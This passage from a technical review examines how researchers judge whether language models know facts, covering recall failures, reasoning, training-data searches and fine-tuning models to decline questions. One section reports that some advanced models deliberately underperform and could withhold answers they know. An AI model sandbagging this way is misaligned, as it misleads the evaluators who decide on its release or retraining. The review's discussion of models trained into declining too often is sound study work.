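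The result doesn't seem to extend to other facts. When Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 items that weren't about words, including arithmetic, the hint worked on only 2.0 per cent, far below the 40 per cent or more that Sok and colleagues found for most models. The two teams used different questions, and Xia and colleagues described the letter in the prompt instead of placing a token at the start of the answer. The requirement of 21 failures probably explains much of the difference too. Sok and colleagues' figure is a share of ordinary mistakes, so it would be wrong to apply it to questions that a model has failed many times in a row.

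### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning is the only form of help that comes entirely from the model. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they did not encode. This seems odd at first, because a question about who played bass in a band leaves nothing to work out.

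Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their parameters. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from *SimpleQA Verified* and half from a collection built from fixed question patterns. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both collections, nearly doubling it in some cases. Questions that need several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main explanation.

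Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on *SimpleQA Verified* and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other collection. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered, but on *SimpleQA Verified* the benefit shrank once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

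The rest seems to come from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning off. The list helped more than filler of similar length. For example, without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. After seeing a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. It still had to supply the ninth king's successor, but that is easier than answering the original question.

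Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer, because the related facts it generates can be false. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference got smaller but didn't disappear.

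Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that reasoning models do not reason about stored facts as well as they can by default. Telling the models to think step by step improved their answers to trivia questions, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning also improved their recall.

A tester who labels questions with reasoning off will therefore mark many facts as unknown that the model can recall with reasoning on. With GPT-5, turning reasoning on would change the label for more than a fifth of Calderon and colleagues' facts.

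### Are long-tail facts missing or unrecalled?

Aijaz and colleagues take the opposite view of the facts their models failed on, which made up most of their Arabic Wikipedia collection. They say these unknowns are missing knowledge rather than failures to extract it, and give two reasons. Depending on the model, 91 to 98 per cent of the unknown facts had no correct answer in any of the eight attempts. A probe could also distinguish unknown facts from known ones using the model's internal state before it answered.

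Neither reason distinguishes a missing fact from one the model has stored but can't recall. In both cases, a tester would usually see zero correct answers in eight attempts. The probe learned from labels based on the model's answers, so it predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If a model had stored a fact but could not recall it, the label would be "unknown" and a good probe would predict that label. The probe in *Inside-Out* instead compares a specific right answer with specific wrong ones.

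Their experiments with reasoning support their position better. Turning on reasoning for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 raised the share of known facts from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English. In each language, the gain was less than 3 per cent of the previously unknown facts. For OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, going from low to high reasoning effort made the reasoning about 20 times longer and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5 to 16.1 per cent. If most of the unknown facts were due to recall failures of the kind Calderon and colleagues describe, reasoning should have recovered far more of them.

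This comparison is rough because the teams set different thresholds for knowing, and a small model may be worse at using reasoning to recall facts. For instance, when Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to reason, it recovered only about a fifth of its unrecalled facts, though that is still many times more than 3 per cent.

The two teams also tested very different facts and models. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and got their most striking results from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Aijaz and colleagues tested only open models, mostly on Arab culture. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B failed to encode 35 per cent of their facts, which were probably much better known than those in the Arabic collection.

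So both teams may be right about what they measured. A leading model that gets a fact from a Wikipedia introduction wrong has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it, while a much smaller model that gets an obscure fact about Arab culture wrong probably never learned it. It is still unclear how much of the obscure material the leading models have stored. Aijaz and colleagues already have a supporting sentence from Wikipedia for each of their facts, so someone could check by cutting each sentence off just before the answer and using it in the passage test.

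Aijaz and colleagues concede that some of the facts may be stored but impossible to extract, and say this would make no practical difference. They are right about a developer who only wants the model to decline these questions, but it would matter to one deciding whether to collect more Arabic text.

### What another thousand attempts would add

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a question with the same prompt, its success rate with that prompt is at most about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This is strong evidence that the prompt rarely produces the answer, but much weaker evidence that the fact is missing from the model's parameters. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, 20 more attempts with the same prompt recovered less than a fifth as many words as giving the model a single letter did.

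A rough calculation shows why a different test is worth more than a longer one. The numbers are invented. Suppose half the facts that a model fails on are encoded, and that ten more attempts with the same prompt would produce a right answer for only 5 per cent of those. After ten more failures, the chance that a given fact is encoded is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times1}\approx 0.49$$

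so the tester has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the tester uses a cut-off passage instead, which a model completes correctly for 90 per cent of encoded facts and, by guessing, for 5 per cent of the others. If the model fails, the chance that the fact is encoded drops to about 10 per cent. If it succeeds, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

The second result depends on how often the passage allows a correct guess. If the model could guess half of the facts it had not stored, a success would raise the chance that it had stored the fact to only 64 per cent. The same applies to a first token or a probe. A tester using such help should first measure how often it produces the right answer for facts the model can't have learned, such as invented ones.

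Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural versions. None of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in overall performance, although answers about individual facts may still have changed. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that wording had large effects in older models. Adding the passage, reversing the question and turning on reasoning all made a clear difference, so a tester with a limited budget should probably try those changes before more paraphrases.

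Failures alone never prove that a model lacks a fact. But if the model fails with reasoning enabled, fails to complete the original passage, and doesn't finish the answer even when given the first token, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the fact.

### Answers withheld on purpose

Recall failures are unintentional, but answer-based tests also rest on Yang and colleagues' assumption that models do not ordinarily hide what they know. Aijaz and colleagues conclude from eight attempts per question that there is no large number of facts that the models know but won't say. However, a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer every time would produce the same record as one that had never learned the fact.

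Recent tests have found that some advanced models deliberately do worse than they could on certain tasks. On ordinary trivia, it still seems reasonable to assume that a model is trying to answer correctly, since nothing in its training would obviously reward wrong answers. The assumption is less safe for dangerous subjects, where developers train models not to answer, and for tests whose results decide whether a model will be released or retrained. Sampling more answers would not help in those cases, and hints might not either, because a model that is withholding an answer can ignore a hint. A probe that ranks candidate answers does not depend in the same way on the model trying to answer, but *Inside-Out* tested it only on models that apparently were.

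## Comparing a model's answers with a search of its training data

Hints and probes can suggest that a model has stored a fact, but they can't show whether the fact was in its training text. For a few open models, researchers can both search the training text and question the model, so they can sort facts into known and unknown by either method. Kusuma and colleagues did this for the largest Pythia model and concluded that labels based on a model's answers are mostly wrong about which facts it lacks.

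### Sorting trivia questions by what Pythia had read

The researchers started with questions and answers from TriviaQA. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out each question's keywords, such as "Arthur Balfour" from a question about who followed him as prime minister, and then searched for training documents that contained both the keywords and the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each of up to 100 of these documents was sufficient to get the answer. If at least one was judged sufficient, they counted the question as answerable. If none of the 100 was and more documents remained, they discarded the question, which happened less than 1 per cent of the time.

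For questions with no supporting document, a search by meaning retrieved the ten closest documents for Llama to check. A question counted as unanswerable only if Llama rejected all ten. The final test set had 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones.

Ten students judged 700 of the documents. Llama agreed with them 82.8 per cent of the time, while two students judging the same document agreed 89.5 per cent of the time. But Llama's mistakes don't cancel out, because one wrong "yes" makes an unanswerable question count as answerable. If Llama wrongly accepted 2 per cent of irrelevant documents at random, a question with 100 irrelevant documents would have an 87 per cent chance of counting as answerable. The true number of unanswerable questions may therefore be well above 594, although the search could also have missed facts in unusual wording, which would lower the number.

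### Where the 94.7 per cent comes from

Cheng and colleagues count a question as unknown unless the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. Kusuma and colleagues report that the training data contains answers to 94.7 per cent of the questions classified as unanswerable under this rule. They argue that the rule detects inconsistent answers rather than missing knowledge.

But 10,672 is also 94.7 per cent of the 11,266 questions in the test set, so a rule that picked questions at random would get the same result.

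The paper gives the figure only once, in its introduction, and doesn't say which questions the researchers used or how many passed the rule. It may just be the overall share of answerable questions. If the researchers did apply the rule to the test set, the share could have stayed at 94.7 per cent only if almost no questions passed, or if those that passed were no more likely to be answerable than the rest. They may instead have used their larger training set, in which 95.3 per cent of questions are answerable. The figure would then be 94.7 per cent if about 12 per cent of questions passed and all of those were answerable, which is believable for this model.

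The figure is within a point of the base rate in every case. It shows that Pythia's training text contains the answers to nearly all TriviaQA questions, so in nearly any group of questions that Pythia gets wrong, most will be answerable from that text. The figure is almost no evidence about whether requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a worse rule than requiring one out of ten.

Pythia's accuracy without further training is better evidence that the two boundaries are far apart, though the paper gives it less prominence. The model correctly answered only 31.3 per cent of the answerable questions. The researchers required an exact match, which probably made this figure too low, but even the best version fine-tuned to answer without documents reached only 41.2 per cent.

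### What right and wrong answers say about the training text

A proper test of answer-based labels would compare the questions a model gets right with those it gets wrong. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) provide the numbers for this in *NanoKnow*. They tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages, on questions that people had typed into Google. They searched the pages for each answer and had another model reject any page that mentioned the answer in an unrelated context.

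The search found supporting pages for 66.2 per cent of the 3,610 questions. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6 per cent of these right, and 0.8 per cent of the others. That gives roughly the following numbers of questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in training text | 468 | 1,922 |
| Answer not found | 10 | 1,210 |

The answer was in the training text for about 98 per cent of the questions the model got right and 61 per cent of those it got wrong, which is only slightly below the 66 per cent for all questions. So a right answer is strong evidence that the training text contained the fact, but a wrong answer is very weak evidence that it didn't. This supports the criticism by Kusuma and colleagues much better than their own figure does. A wrong answer from a stronger model should be better evidence that the fact was missing, since a stronger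 model correctly answers more of the questions whose answers are in its training text.

Gu and colleagues take the 0.8 per cent to confirm that their "not found" labels are accurate. It supports the labels to some extent, but a fact that the search missed is probably rare or oddly worded, so a small model would probably fail on it too.

### One document or ten thousand

Defining the boundary by training data also requires choosing how many documents must contain a fact. Both of these studies use a threshold of one document, although a model is much more likely to learn a fact that appears many times in its training data.

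In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in several open collections of training text. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for instance, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Labelling the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000.

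People who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but little on those with few, because the original model had mostly got them wrong too. This is good evidence that the documents themselves affected the model's accuracy.

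The counts of matching documents are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. They also dropped every question with no matching documents, assuming their program had missed the relevant documents. Their results therefore show how accuracy changes with the number of documents, but not what happens when a fact is absent from the training data.

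Later tests found the same pattern. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on those found in five or fewer, though the smallest model got almost everything wrong however often the answer appeared. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears under any name from how often a particular name appears. Both frequencies were correlated with accuracy in Pythia and the other open-data models tested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. By its argument, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

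Researchers can also search for a model's wrong answer. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that when Llama models named the wrong college for a senator, the right one was often in C4, a public web collection used in place of Llama's undisclosed training data. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama 3 70B recommended, 21 appeared in C4. Similar searches for several models showed that some of these names belonged to files inside someone's own project or to packages that no longer exist. But when models described meetings between historical figures who never met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. A search can therefore help distinguish fabrications from errors based on text that a model misremembered or took out of context.

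### Output probabilities track correctness

Kusuma and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Pythia gave its own answers to answerable and unanswerable questions. The two distributions were nearly indistinguishable, and the researchers conclude that output probability can't show when a model should decline to answer.

That doesn't follow, because most of Pythia's answers to answerable questions were wrong. Suppose Pythia always gave its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones, and got every unanswerable question wrong. The AUC for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones would still be only

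$$0.313\times 1+0.687\times 0.5\approx 0.66$$

because 68.7 per cent of the answerable questions would look just like the unanswerable ones. Output probability could therefore be a perfect guide to whether Pythia is right and a poor guide to whether it has read the answer.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested how well the probability a model gives its answer predicts whether the answer is right. They used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public, and counted how often word sequences from each question and answer appeared in that text. On all three question sets, probability predicted correctness better than any of the counts. On equal numbers of right and wrong TriviaQA answers, a cut-off on probability classified 76 per cent correctly, and adding the counts raised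 this to 78 per cent at best.

Counts can do better when they are used to check the specific claim a model makes. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had OLMo 2 models search Wikipedia when the names in the question were rare in the training text, or when the model had just written a sentence linking two names that never appeared near each other in that text. On questions that combine facts from several articles, the 13-billion-parameter model got 41.7 per cent right, compared with 29.7 per cent for the best competing method. Most of the competing methods used the model's own uncertainty to decide when to search. But the new method also writes its search queries differently, so the gain may not come entirely from the counts.

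Min and colleagues note that if two names never appear together in the training data, the model probably has no basis for linking them, but two names can appear together many times without the claim being true. OLMo 2's training text also worked as a substitute for the secret data behind other models, presumably because popular facts are common in every large web crawl. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B gained 14.1 points over the best alternative on the same questions.

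### Does retrieval reveal knowledge or supply it?

Kusuma and colleagues used the training text to build a benchmark and a better system, RETAIN, which fetches the ten training documents closest in meaning to a question. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia checks whether any of them contains enough information to answer it. If so, another fine-tuned copy answers using that document, and if not, the system outputs "I don't know".

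They scored each method by precision $P$, the share of its answers that are right, and recall $R$, the share of answerable questions it gets right. These combine into

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

RETAIN scored 58.57, compared with 40.11 for the best method without documents, which trains Pythia to say whether it is sure of its answer.

This score measures accuracy much more than honesty. The test set has so few unanswerable questions that declining all of them would have raised the untrained model's score of 30.78 by less than one point. The published precision and recall imply that the best method without documents declined only about ten of the 11,266 questions. RETAIN declined about 1,950, of which at least 1,350 were answerable by the benchmark's definition.

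RETAIN scored higher mainly because more of its answers were right. The researchers say retrieval helps the model recall what it read in training, but a retrieved document often contains the answer, so a model can copy an answer it never learned.

They offer one piece of evidence for recall. When they replaced the search with a document already known to be relevant, the score was 68.28 if the document came from Pythia's training text and 60.61 if it came from TriviaQA. They conclude that familiar text works better. But the Pythia documents may just have been more helpful. Llama had read them alongside the correct answers and approved them as sufficient, and the paper describes no such check on the TriviaQA documents.

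The nanochat results allow a better test. For each question in another collection, SQuAD, Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-parameter model a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The passages raised accuracy from 11.4 to 67.2 per cent on questions whose answers were in the training text and from 1.5 to 55.4 per cent on the rest, a gain of about 55 points in both cases. If the passages had worked mainly by helping the model retrieve stored facts, the gain should have been far larger for the first group.

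In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the documents instead of the questions. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and let them search either their own training documents or new ones from the same web collection. New documents helped at least as much as training documents. For the larger models, training documents gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of new ones, measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This again suggests that the models were mostly reading answers from the documents rather than recalling them. The result isn't conclusive, because a new web page may repeat facts from the training documents.

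A large gain can also make it unlikely that the retrieved passages only helped the model recall answers it had stored. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B got 1.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions right on its own and 74.0 per cent with passages from standard public training collections. It is hard to believe that a model this small had stored most of those answers. Fang and colleagues conclude instead, rightly it seems, that pretraining leaves much of the information in a dataset unused.

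A tester who wants to know what a model has stored shouldn't count answers it gives when given a relevant document, unless the document leaves out the answer, as the passages used by Calderon and colleagues do.

### Predicting exposure from the model's internal states

Even if nobody can search a model's training text, its internal states might show whether it was trained on something. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) tried to predict this and, separately, whether the model's response could be trusted. Like Allen-Zhu and Li, Suslov used invented biographies. Suslov fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model on questions and answers about 1,000 people, until it correctly answered all 384 training questions in a sample, and kept another 1,000 people out of the training.

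One small classifier used the model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the training had included the biographies of everyone in the question, only one of two people, or nobody. It was right 67 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up. Another classifier also used the internal state after the response, and rated the response as reliable, questionable or lacking training evidence. It was right 74 to 75 per cent of the time.

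This is weak evidence that exposure is harder to detect than reliability, because the two sets of labels were almost identical. A response counted as reliable only if the training had included the person and the answer was right. All responses about excluded people counted as lacking evidence, even correct ones, and all responses to mixed questions counted as questionable. The model got 798 of the 800 test questions about included people right, so the labels differed on only two of 2,000 questions. The second classifier probably did better because it could see the response.

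An experiment that separates exposure from reliability needs facts that the model has read but can't recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had thousands of these. Suslov describes the results as preliminary because they come from a single random seed and the reported scores are the best on the test set.

### Which boundary should decide when a model answers?

The argument for the training-data boundary is that a model's failures can often be fixed. Fine-tuning raised the share of answerable questions that Pythia got right from 31 to 41 per cent. If a developer had used Pythia's earlier answers to label which questions it should decline, those would have included many that it got right after fine-tuning. A search of the training text would give the same labels before and after fine-tuning. It also doesn't count a lucky guess as knowledge, and it can show a user the document behind an answer.

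One objection to this boundary is that users would get many wrong answers. If the fine-tuned Pythia followed it perfectly, answering all 10,672 answerable questions and declining the other 594, nearly six in ten of its answers would still be wrong by the benchmark's grading. The model would be honest by Kusuma and colleagues' definition, but few people would want to rely on it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the model will be trained further. Kusuma and colleagues think a model that has read the answer should learn to give it, which is reasonable advice for someone still training the model. For a finished model working without documents, how often it gets such questions right is the better guide, provided the developer measures this after the last round of training.

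A system that can search while it answers doesn't need either boundary. RETAIN's classifier checks whether a given document has enough information to answer a question, and it could do the same with a page published yesterday, which can't be in Pythia's training data.

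## What happens when models are trained on these labels

Developers label questions known or unknown mainly to train a model to decline the ones it would get wrong. The training also tests the labels. If the labels were random, a model could learn how often to say "I don't know" but not when, so it would decline questions it could answer as often as questions it couldn't.

### From a label to a training example

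Yang and colleagues turned 8,000 labelled TriviaQA questions into examples for fine-tuning Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Their thresholded version pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, chosen at random, and each unknown question with a standard apology. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give these responses, and the developer hopes it will also decline unknown questions outside the fine-tuning examples.

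A second version adds the model's confidence to the answers for known questions. If nine of the ten answers were correct, the example might begin "I'm about 90% confident". The third, per-sample version replaces each wrong answer among the ten with "I don't know".

### Measuring honesty

Yang and colleagues gave the model the same test questions before and after training and took one greedy answer each time. The prudence score covers the questions that the model didn't get right either time. It is the share of these that the trained model declines:

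$$\text{prudence}=\frac{\text{declined}}{\text{declined}+\text{wrong}}$$

The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model got right before training that it now declines. The honesty score combines the two:

$$\text{honesty}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{prudence}+1-\text{over-conservativeness}\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it declines 6 of those 60, so its over-conservativeness is 10 per cent. Of the other 40, it declines 24, gets 12 wrong and now gets 4 right. Its prudence is 24/36, or 67 per cent, and its honesty is 78 per cent.

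A model has an honesty score of 50 per cent if it never declines, always declines, or declines at random without changing its other answers. A score above 50 therefore means that the model declines more often on questions the original model failed than on those it got right. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, in per cent.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
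| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know", no training | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 |
| Training on correct answers only | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 71.47 |
| Thresholded labels | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
| Thresholded labels with confidence in words | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
| Per-sample labels | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

A model can learn from these labels. After training on per-sample labels, the model declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and about a sixth of those it used to get right. Its accuracy fell by almost five points as a result. The training had little effect on other tasks such as summarizing and creative writing, where GPT-4 rated the model's helpfulness at 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 before training.

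The thresholded version still answered more than half of the questions it should have declined, partly because its threshold is lenient. If the model gets a question right once in ten attempts, the question counts as known and the model is trained to answer it. Its greedy answer will usually be wrong, though, and the test will then penalize it. The confidence version uses the same rule but scored 11 points higher on prudence, so the share of correct answers seems to give the model useful information that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

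### What a circular test can show

The test is circular in one respect, because the training and test labels both depend on whether the model answered correctly. Later researchers often use the same design. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for example, defines a test question as known if the model answered it correctly before training.

A high score on such a test shows that the trained model can predict which questions, including new ones, the original would have got wrong. That is useful for reducing wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the facts it declines to give. The score also doesn't reveal a grader's consistent mistakes, because the training and test labels share them.

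To avoid this circularity, a tester needs questions that can be classed as unknown without relying on the model's answers. Yang and colleagues' questions about papers from 2023 nearly meet this requirement, because the model had almost certainly not read those papers. The original model declined none of these questions, while the thresholded version declined 34.2 per cent and the per-sample version 86.2 per cent. The per-sample version declined only 9.4 per cent of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and always answered correctly.

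This is better evidence than the honesty scores, but questions about research papers also look harder than general trivia. A model could learn to decline any question that looks obscure, even when it knows the answer. Asking about famous older papers in the same style would help test for this.

Cheng and colleagues tested fine-tuning with 8,857 questions about invented entities, which no model could have learned about. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model declined 98.0 per cent of them after fine-tuning on their labels. It declined 91.7 per cent with a prompt alone, so the test was too easy to show much about the labels.

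Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to come from the model being trained. With its own labels, Llama 2 either got right or rightly declined 74.8 per cent of TriviaQA questions. That share fell to 69.0 per cent with labels made for Mistral 7B and 61.9 per cent with labels made for Baichuan 2 7B. They conclude that each model needs its own labels. But the other models' labels also marked more questions as unknown, so the share may have fallen because Llama 2 learned to decline too often. A fairer comparison would keep the proportion of unknown labels the same.

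### One answer or ten out of ten

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler label based on the model's single answer to each question. Each training example contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The trained model gives an answer followed by one of these two phrases.

The R-Tuning paper ranked the answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when the right answers come first. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, R-Tuning scored 68.9 per cent on a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the gain on another collection was less than half a point, and on subjects absent from its training, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

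A variant that ignored whether the model's answers were correct generally did even better. It sampled ten answers to each question and used "I am unsure" for the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This suggests that a model can learn to report its uncertainty without anyone grading its answers, though the training examples still need correct answers.

At the other extreme, Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. After fine-tuning, their model answered 28.6 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly and declined to answer another 19.2 per cent that were labelled known. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fall in accuracy from 45.05 per cent, but that figure is the share of questions that met the strict rule. The model also got some of the other questions right,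 so its accuracy before fine-tuning must have been higher, and the real loss was probably larger.

The binomial formula shows why a strict rule has this effect. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of "I don't know" towards the share of similar questions labelled unknown, and greedy decoding then turns a probability above roughly one half into a refusal every time. Under the strict rule, half of the questions with success rate $p$ are labelled unknown when

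$$p^{10}=0.5,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.93$$

A model that learned these labels perfectly would therefore decline questions that it answers correctly nine times in ten. Under the lenient rule, the corresponding success rate is about 0.07, so the model would answer questions that it gets wrong about nine times in ten.

Cheng and colleagues recovered much of the loss with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For known questions, they treated the correct answer as better than "I don't know". The share of correct answers rose to 39.3 per cent.

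They also report that a higher threshold makes a model more truthful, meaning that it more often answers correctly or rightly declines. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring. If the test uses the same threshold as the training, a higher threshold marks more questions as unknown, so more refusals count as right. At the strictest threshold, a model that declined every question would score 55 per cent.

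### Training on facts the model does not know

R-Tuning's training data includes correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so it may train the model on new facts. To study how training on new facts affects a model, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sets of questions with different proportions of facts from SliCK's Unknown category, then tested it on other questions.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, its answers to other questions got worse. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, out of $|D|$ in total, this formula fitted its test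 accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

When Unknown facts make up half of the training set, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on types of question that were absent from training.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. The table gives its accuracy on the test questions, in per cent. The last four columns are from the end of training, after 50 passes.

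| Training questions | All, at best point | All, at end | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

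With every training set, accuracy was highest on HighlyKnown questions and lowest on Unknown ones. These questions were labelled before training and the model had not trained on them, so the categories predict later behaviour. Training on MaybeKnown questions worked best. Facts that the model recalls only with some prompts seem to give it practice in recalling similar facts, while HighlyKnown facts leave little to improve.

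Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set that was half Unknown. At its best point in training, the new model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, so it got 36 per cent of all the questions right and 22 per cent wrong. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43 per cent right and 57 per cent wrong. The new model avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost, which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

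### Why new facts disturb old ones

These results came from a single model, but in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the smallest Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

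One explanation is that training on Unknown facts teaches a model to answer without knowledge. Another is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested both by teaching a model the countries of many invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4.

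Neither a habit of guessing nor a lack of room would explain this difference, since both groups contained equally many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. In their mathematical account, learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to

$$\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

the overlap between the lists of numbers that represent the two subjects inside the model. Mixing parts of codes into the realistic names supported this. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and finally 10.3 for fully realistic names, in the same order as the overlap. The test covers facts that the model used to know, though, so a habit of guessing could still explain wrong answers about facts it never knew.

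The best remedy was self-distillation. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalized the model for drifting away from the copy's output probabilities:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards learning the new examples, the second keeps the model close to the copy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With this penalty, the loss on old facts shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93 per cent of the new ones. When the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, a developer can instead freeze the parts of the network that would store most of them.

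Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set lowered accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, a middle category, from about 64 to 43 per cent, a larger fall than for HighlyKnown facts. So the labels that are hardest to estimate by sampling are also among the most likely to be out of date after training.

### Labelling questions during training

Recomputing labels as the model learns keeps them current. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. The method draws eight responses to a question, rewards or penalizes each, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

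A simple reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, when the model gets many questions wrong, this reward can teach it to stop answering. If seven of eight responses to a question are wrong and the other is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.875, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. In some runs the model soon declined every question, and then it could learn nothing more because all eight rewards were equal. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

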